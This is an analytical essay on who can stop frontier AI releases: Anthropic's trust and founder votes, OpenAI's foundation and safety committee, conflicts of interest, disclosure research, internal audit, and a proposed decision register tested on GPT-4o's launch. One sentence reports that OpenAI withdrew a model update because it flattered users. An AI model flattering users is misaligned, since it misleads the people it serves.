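The trust can choose most of the directors but has no direct power to dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) says it also has no authority over strategy or daily management. To stop a training run, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen, or replace them with directors who would order it. The blogger thezvi calls one of the trust's board seats "trickier" than the rest. If the trust has a majority of only one seat, any special condition on the trickier seat could decide a dispute with the founders.

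The trust has no expiry date, but the founders' control can end. If fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic cancels the Class F and Class E shares without paying for them, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Two founders could therefore keep the controlling vote for about a year and a half after the other five left.

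### When founders and employees can overrule the trust

When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard, because the trust was an experiment and might fail, but did not publish the majority required. thezvi reads the 2026 prospectus as allowing the co-founders and employees to overrule the trust if they act together. That implies that neither group can do so alone, and that the founders' 50.1 per cent is not enough without the employees' Class E votes.

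The cover page of the prospectus doesn't list the "certain limited matters" on which Class E votes or give the majorities required. Popular AI describes the matters as "specified protections", which suggests that employees vote on changes to the company's structure, such as the trust's right to choose directors, and not on each decision the trustees make. If so, founders and employees who opposed the trustees' choice of a director would have to weaken or remove the trust's power to choose, which would be more drastic and more public than reversing a single choice. The exact list matters because a power to change the rules during a dispute could be as effective as a power to reverse the decision.

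Anthropic allots Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares employees have pledged to charity, according to thezvi. An employee who has pledged nothing would have little or no vote. About half of the 5,300 staff take part in the company's donation programme, and even their votes would be unequal. For example, if 500 early employees had each pledged 100,000 shares and 2,150 later ones had each pledged 5,000, the early employees would have about 82 per cent of the votes, despite being less than a fifth of the donors and under a tenth of the staff.

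There is a sensible case for this rule. Employees who have given shares away gain less personally from a high share price, and they have shown that they care about something other than their own wealth. The rule also stops new recruits from gaining influence over the trust merely because they received large share grants. However, the earlier arithmetic on donations showed that a pledge can increase an employee's interest in the share price on behalf of charities. Early employees are also likely to have worked with the founders longest, and so to find it hardest to vote against them.

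The employees' role weakens the trust if nobody could otherwise overrule the trustees. It protects the trust if the founders could otherwise overrule them alone, because the founders would then need the agreement of staff, who could refuse if they wanted restraint. OpenAI's staff had no such vote in 2023 but reversed their board's decision anyway by threatening to leave. A formal vote, if secret, at least lets doubters dissent without their colleagues knowing, whereas colleagues can see who has not signed a public letter.

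### The case for founder control, and the case against

In the months before the listing, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its founders extra votes to protect its leaders from outside shareholders, and that those leaders had never had extra votes before. Investors who wanted to replace Dario Amodei for postponing a training run could not outvote the founders or remove the directors the trust had chosen. Anthropic also says the structure would make a hostile takeover harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

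The arrangement has two other advantages. A founder's say over the Class F vote doesn't depend on how many shares the founder owns, so nobody has to hold on to a fortune to keep control. The vote also belongs to seven people, whereas SpaceX's listing concentrated power in Elon Musk, as The Straits Times observes. Investors have often objected to unequal votes, but their returns have not obviously suffered. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that listed with several classes of shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. This may be because better companies can demand share structures that favor their founders, and share returns do not measure safety.

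The main objection is that the founders hold the controlling vote and have the most to lose from a delay. Each would lose about $2.0 billion if the shares fell by 10 per cent. According to UA.News, Anthropic warns investors that the interests of the founders and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders. The founders' interests may also differ from the public's. Anthropic told investors, according to thezvi, that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI, and that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Founders who believe this have a reason to resist a trustee who wants the company to stop, even if they don't care about money.

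The trustees might also lack the knowledge to challenge the executives. Four of the five seats are filled, and none of the four trustees is known mainly for work on AI safety. They are Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. thezvi concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. The trust's power to demand an outside review partly makes up for this, but the trustees first have to suspect that something is wrong, and they get their information from the executives who run the programme.

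Trustees may have no financial interest in Anthropic, but the directors they choose can. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix and Anthropic's lead independent director, had rights to 9,410 shares before the listing, worth about $780,000 at the listing price, according to Financial Express. A charitable fund he set up had also expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. Financial Express also reports a proposed $3 million purchase involving Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Liddell is one of only two members of the board's safety and risk committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). These are small sums for wealthy men, and they are not evidence of bad judgement. But Anthropic could avoid any question of whether shares affect the committee's judgement by asking its members to own none.

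The Standard adds that the trust's control exempts Anthropic from a Nasdaq rule requiring an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on its nominating committee. The trust is meant to check the executives, but its control makes it easier for one of them to help choose board candidates. The trustees can ignore the committee's suggestions for the board seats they fill, and they would be wise to search for candidates themselves.

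The trustees could also have charitable interests. Anthropic's founders have not said who will receive the billions they have pledged, but global health, the field Shah's organisation works in, is an obvious candidate. Nothing suggests that he has sought any of the money. The trust could remove this possible conflict by requiring any organisation that employs a trustee to refuse gifts from Anthropic's founders and staff.

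Anthropic's structure would protect a cautious decision by the founders from impatient investors much better than it would protect the public from a reckless one. The founders already have the votes to resist investors. To stop the founders, trustees who depend on management for information would have to replace directors, persuade the new ones to defy the founders, and then keep enough employees on their side to survive an attempt to overrule them.

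### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's formal structure gives its non-profit parent more authority. Under a restructuring in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation can appoint and remove every director of OpenAI Group, the company that builds the models. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, whose agreement was needed, obtained conditions on safety. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards and halt a release.

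The committee was less independent at first. OpenAI created it on 28 May 2024, two weeks after the disputed launch of GPT-4o, and Altman was one of its members. He left that September, when the committee became an oversight body under Zico Kolter, a professor of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter has the technical knowledge that Anthropic's trustees mostly lack. He sits on the Foundation's board but only observes meetings of the company's board, so he does not have to defend the company's commercial plans.

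Most of his colleagues are in a weaker position. At the time of the restructuring, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so in overruling the company they would often have been overruling their own decisions. The Foundation also received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. A 10 per cent fall in its value would have left the Foundation with $13 billion less for charitable work. People who run a foundation want it to have more to give, even though the directors would not lose that money personally.

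The committee also needs to hear about problems. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and executives see the evidence first, and the AI Whistleblower Initiative found no direct route to the committee for an employee who disagreed with how the company had handled a concern. Without such a route, the committee could have full authority to stop a model but might never learn of a reason to use it. Giving staff the chair's contact details and letting the committee hire its own technical adviser would cost almost nothing.

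### Sam Altman's other investments

Altman received no shares in OpenAI when it restructured in 2025. His best-known financial interests are in other companies, some of which do business with OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal estimated in June 2024 that his holdings were worth at least $2.8 billion. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, told the newspaper that Altman had followed the company's rules and been open about his investments.

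When OpenAI made a deal with the social media company Reddit in May 2024, it disclosed that Altman was a shareholder and said that its chief operating officer had led the deal and its independent directors had approved it. Altman recused himself from talks about OpenAI buying electricity from Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. In April 2025 he stepped down as chairman of Oklo, which designs nuclear reactors, partly so that Oklo could consider deals with AI companies, including OpenAI.

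Earlier arrangements were less clear. Wired later reported that in 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of chips from Rain, a start-up in which Altman had invested. Altman was also the legal owner of the OpenAI Startup Fund until 2024. OpenAI described this as a temporary arrangement and said he had no financial interest in the fund. Helen Toner, a former director, said he had not told the board about his ownership. Both statements can be true, since a legal owner may not profit from a fund, but directors cannot manage a conflict of interest they do not know about.

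Altman's recusal from a purchase addresses the risk that OpenAI will overpay a company he partly owns, but does little about conflicts of interest in safety decisions. Electricity companies gain when AI developers build more data centres, so an energy investor has some interest in faster capability development even if OpenAI never buys from him. There is no public evidence that this interest affected a release. The directors could still ask Altman for a list of investments that would gain from faster growth in computing, and exclude him from votes on starting the largest training runs.

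### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. Its founders negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. The senior staff on its internal safety councils have good access to information, but they work for Google and are paid partly in its shares. Executives at Alphabet, Google's parent company, can overrule the councils. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of Alphabet's votes.

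Mark Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive of Meta and controls about three-fifths of its votes. Meta's directors could legally stop a model, but he could replace them at the next election. Meta also has an independent Oversight Board, whose rulings on individual posts bind the company. Meta funded the Oversight Board through a trust so that the company could not easily cut off the money. A powerful founder can therefore hand over some decisions when he wants to, but the Oversight Board has no power over the training or release of AI models.

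| Body | How it learns of a danger | What it can do | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Executives, and outside reviews it can demand | Replace a majority of the directors | Founders and employees can together overrule it |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Executives and the Safety Advisory Group | Halt a release | The Foundation it belongs to owns a large part of the company |
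| Google DeepMind's safety councils | Their members' own work | Advise or object within the company | Members are employees, and executives can overrule them |
| Meta's board | Executives | Halt a release or dismiss the chief executive | Zuckerberg can replace the directors |

OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power over a single release, while Anthropic's trustees have the fewest personal financial conflicts. As far as the public knows, neither group has yet had to stop a model that the company's founders and most of its staff wanted to launch.

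### Who decides when everyone owns shares

Recusal means standing aside from a decision because of a personal interest in it. It works well when few people have such an interest. At a company that pays nearly everyone in shares, a strict recusal rule would disqualify the chief executive, the safety staff and most of the board.

Courts have faced the same difficulty. In *United States v. Will* (1980), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether Congress could cancel pay rises for federal judges. Every federal judge, including the justices, had a stake in the answer. The justices ruled anyway, under an old principle that a judge with an interest may hear a case if nobody else can. The principle is reasonable as a last resort, but an AI company, unlike the Supreme Court, can appoint decision-makers who have no stake because they own no shares.

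It can also distinguish small interests from large ones. A 10 per cent fall from the listing price would cost Hastings about $78,000 on his own shares, and an Anthropic co-founder about 25,000 times as much. Treating them alike would exclude an experienced director for very little gain. A better rule would set a limit, such as one year's director's fee, and anyone above it would leave before the vote. They could still present evidence and answer questions, because the founders know things about the model that nobody else does.

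The rule can be stricter for going ahead than for stopping. A company can still release a model that a conflicted executive wrongly delayed, but it may be unable to undo the harm from one the executive wrongly released. It could therefore let any senior executive stop a run, but require approval from people without large holdings to continue it. An executive might stop a colleague's project out of rivalry, but a quick review by the same independent directors would limit the damage.

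At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. For models beyond the most serious thresholds, the company could give the final decision to three directors who own no shares and were chosen by the trust. The founders would lose their vote on perhaps one or two decisions a year and keep control of everything else.

Recusal fails if the recused person has already settled the matter. A chief executive can abstain from the vote on a release after choosing the testers, setting the launch date and deciding what the directors read. Subordinates who remain involved also know what he wants. The chief operating officer who led OpenAI's talks with Reddit reported to Altman, so the approval of the independent directors mattered more than Altman's absence. Recusal from a release should therefore begin when the company plans the tests.

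### What disclosure does to advice

Disclosure is the most popular remedy for conflicts of interest because it is easy and nobody has to give anything up. But it can make advice worse. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people were paid for accurately guessing the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Their advisers, who could study the jar closely, stood to gain from high guesses and exaggerated more when they had to disclose this.

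Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by about $4, so the guessers needed to take an extra $4 off the advice to be no worse off. They took off less than an extra $3, so their final guesses rose by about $1.30 and they earned less money. They knew the adviser was biased but could not work out by how much.

The advisers seem to have had two reasons to exaggerate. Some may have expected the guessers to discount their advice and raised it to compensate. Others may have felt that, having given a warning, they no longer had to be fair. For either reason, a founder who opens a release meeting by reminding everyone of his shares may then argue harder for the launch, and colleagues may find it awkward to mention the shares again. In later experiments, Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) found that people trusted advice less after a disclosure but felt more pressure to follow it, because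 refusing would look like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party made the disclosure, or when people could decide in private.

Directors have lawyers and months to think, so they may discount advice more skilfully than students guessing the value of coins. Disclosure can also change what people own. Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest, and many gave it up when they knew they would have to disclose it. A director who must publish a planned share purchase may decide not to make it.

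These findings suggest three rules. The company secretary, rather than the person with the interest, should circulate a list of holdings before the meeting. Directors should record a provisional view in writing before they hear from anyone on the list. The list should also go to someone with the power to exclude a person, since colleagues who can only listen are in much the same position as the guessers.

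### An auditor inside the company

Directors often know only what managers tell them. *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (Jonas Schuett, 2023) proposes giving the board its own source of information inside the company. Internal auditors are employees, but they report directly to the board, normally to its audit committee, rather than to the chief executive.

Schuett uses a model common in large companies, which separates the people who take risks from those who check them. Researchers and product managers are responsible for the risks of what they build. Safety and risk specialists advise and challenge them. Internal auditors, who belong to neither group, check whether both are doing their jobs. The auditors would ask whether the testers had enough time, whether someone answered the objections, and whether the company followed its own safety framework, but they would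 not decide whether a model is dangerous. They could also receive reports from staff who do not trust their managers.

Whom an internal auditor reports to matters more than the auditor's title. In 2002, Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the American telephone company WorldCom, found that the company had disguised billions of dollars of ordinary costs as investments. The chief financial officer, Scott Sullivan, who was behind the scheme and had authority over her department, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the chairman of the board's audit committee instead, and the board dismissed Sullivan within weeks. Sullivan could have ended the inquiry if she had had no one else to report to.

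At an AI company, the committee should therefore appoint the chief auditor, set the auditor's pay and have sole power to dismiss them. The committee's members should own few or no shares, and the auditor should own none. At Anthropic, the auditor could also send every report to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so that the trustees would get information the executives had not selected. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee is the natural recipient for these reports.

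A small team could check a useful number of decisions. Suppose a company makes 200 important safety decisions in a year and skips the required challenge in ten of them. An auditor who examined 30 randomly chosen decisions would have about an 81 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten. If managers did not know which decisions the auditor would choose, they would have a reason to follow the rules in all of them.

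Schuett accepts that auditors slow a company down, that executives can win them over, and that they can only catch bad practices they recognise. An auditor who has never trained a model may check that a form is complete without noticing that the test it describes was far too easy. Hiring former researchers would help with that, but would bring back the problem of auditors being friends with the people they check. Internal audit also cannot help if the board does not want to know about problems, though the board will find it harder to claim ignorance because its audit committee will have received the report.

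### A register of decisions, tried on GPT-4o

An auditor needs records to check. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that AI companies record every consequential decision in a register before acting on it. Each entry would cover the sources of the evidence, any prior objections, the person responsible for the decision, the company's ability to halt or reverse it, and the result. An independent supervisor would read the whole entry. The public would see a summary that leaves out the names of those who objected, so that a junior employee could object safely. The summary would name anyone who overrode a warning.

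The companion document, a governance map, lists who holds each power, who can override them and which body must be told about an override. A company could publish both documents without a new law and without revealing anything about how its models work.

OpenAI's launch of GPT-4o in May 2024 is a good test case because some safety staff and the company still disagree about whether its leaders rushed the testing.

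| Entry | What is public | What a record made before the launch would add |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Staff tested for catastrophic risks in one week | The planned tests, the finished ones and the dates |
| Challenge | Some staff felt rushed; one tester thought a week was enough | Whether anyone asked for more time, and the written answer |
| Decision | OpenAI's leaders set the launch date | The name of the person who approved the launch |
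| Reversal | OpenAI ran the model on its own systems and could withdraw it | The result that would lead to withdrawal, and who could order it |
| Outcome | Unnamed sources said it exceeded an internal standard for persuasion; OpenAI later rated that risk "medium" | Both results, with an explanation of any difference |

The second row would settle most of the dispute. If nobody had asked for more time, the complaints would look like ordinary stress before a launch. If a tester had asked for another week and a named executive had refused because of Google's conference, readers could judge that reason. The fourth row would have been easy to complete. OpenAI showed in April 2025 that it could reverse a change to the model, when it withdrew an update within days because it flattered users.

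A governance map from May 2024 would have shown that OpenAI's leaders could approve the launch and that its board could reverse their decision. It would not have included a safety committee, because OpenAI had not yet created one. A map from June would have listed Altman among both the leaders who approved releases and the members of the committee that oversaw safety, so readers could have seen the problem three months before he left the committee.

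Rosenbacke and colleagues also set a standard for judging such documents. A company's answer must include a named person, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and either a power to stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation, or an admission that nobody has. They consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge more informative than the number of stops, since a company that listens early rarely needs to stop anything. By this standard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's power to replace directors over a safety dispute remains a claim until the trustees use or rehearse it. A rehearsal could simply be a day when they receive an invented warning and have to show whom they would call, what they could order and how long it would take.

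Keeping the register would take little time. If a company recorded 300 decisions a year and each entry took two hours, the work would occupy about a third of one employee's time. A bigger worry is that the register could change how staff behave. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare this to a surgeon who keeps his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients, so they want reviewers to judge how someone made a decision, not how it turned out. Staff might also write entries with lawyers in mind, or record an objection only after the decision. The paper offers arguments and analogies but no trial of the register, and three of its four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of review.

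Their five entries do not include the interests of the people named. One more line could record the approximate shareholding of whoever approved each decision and whoever objected to it. After a few years, an auditor could check whether people with large holdings had approved models that people with small holdings wanted to delay, and which group had turned out to be right.
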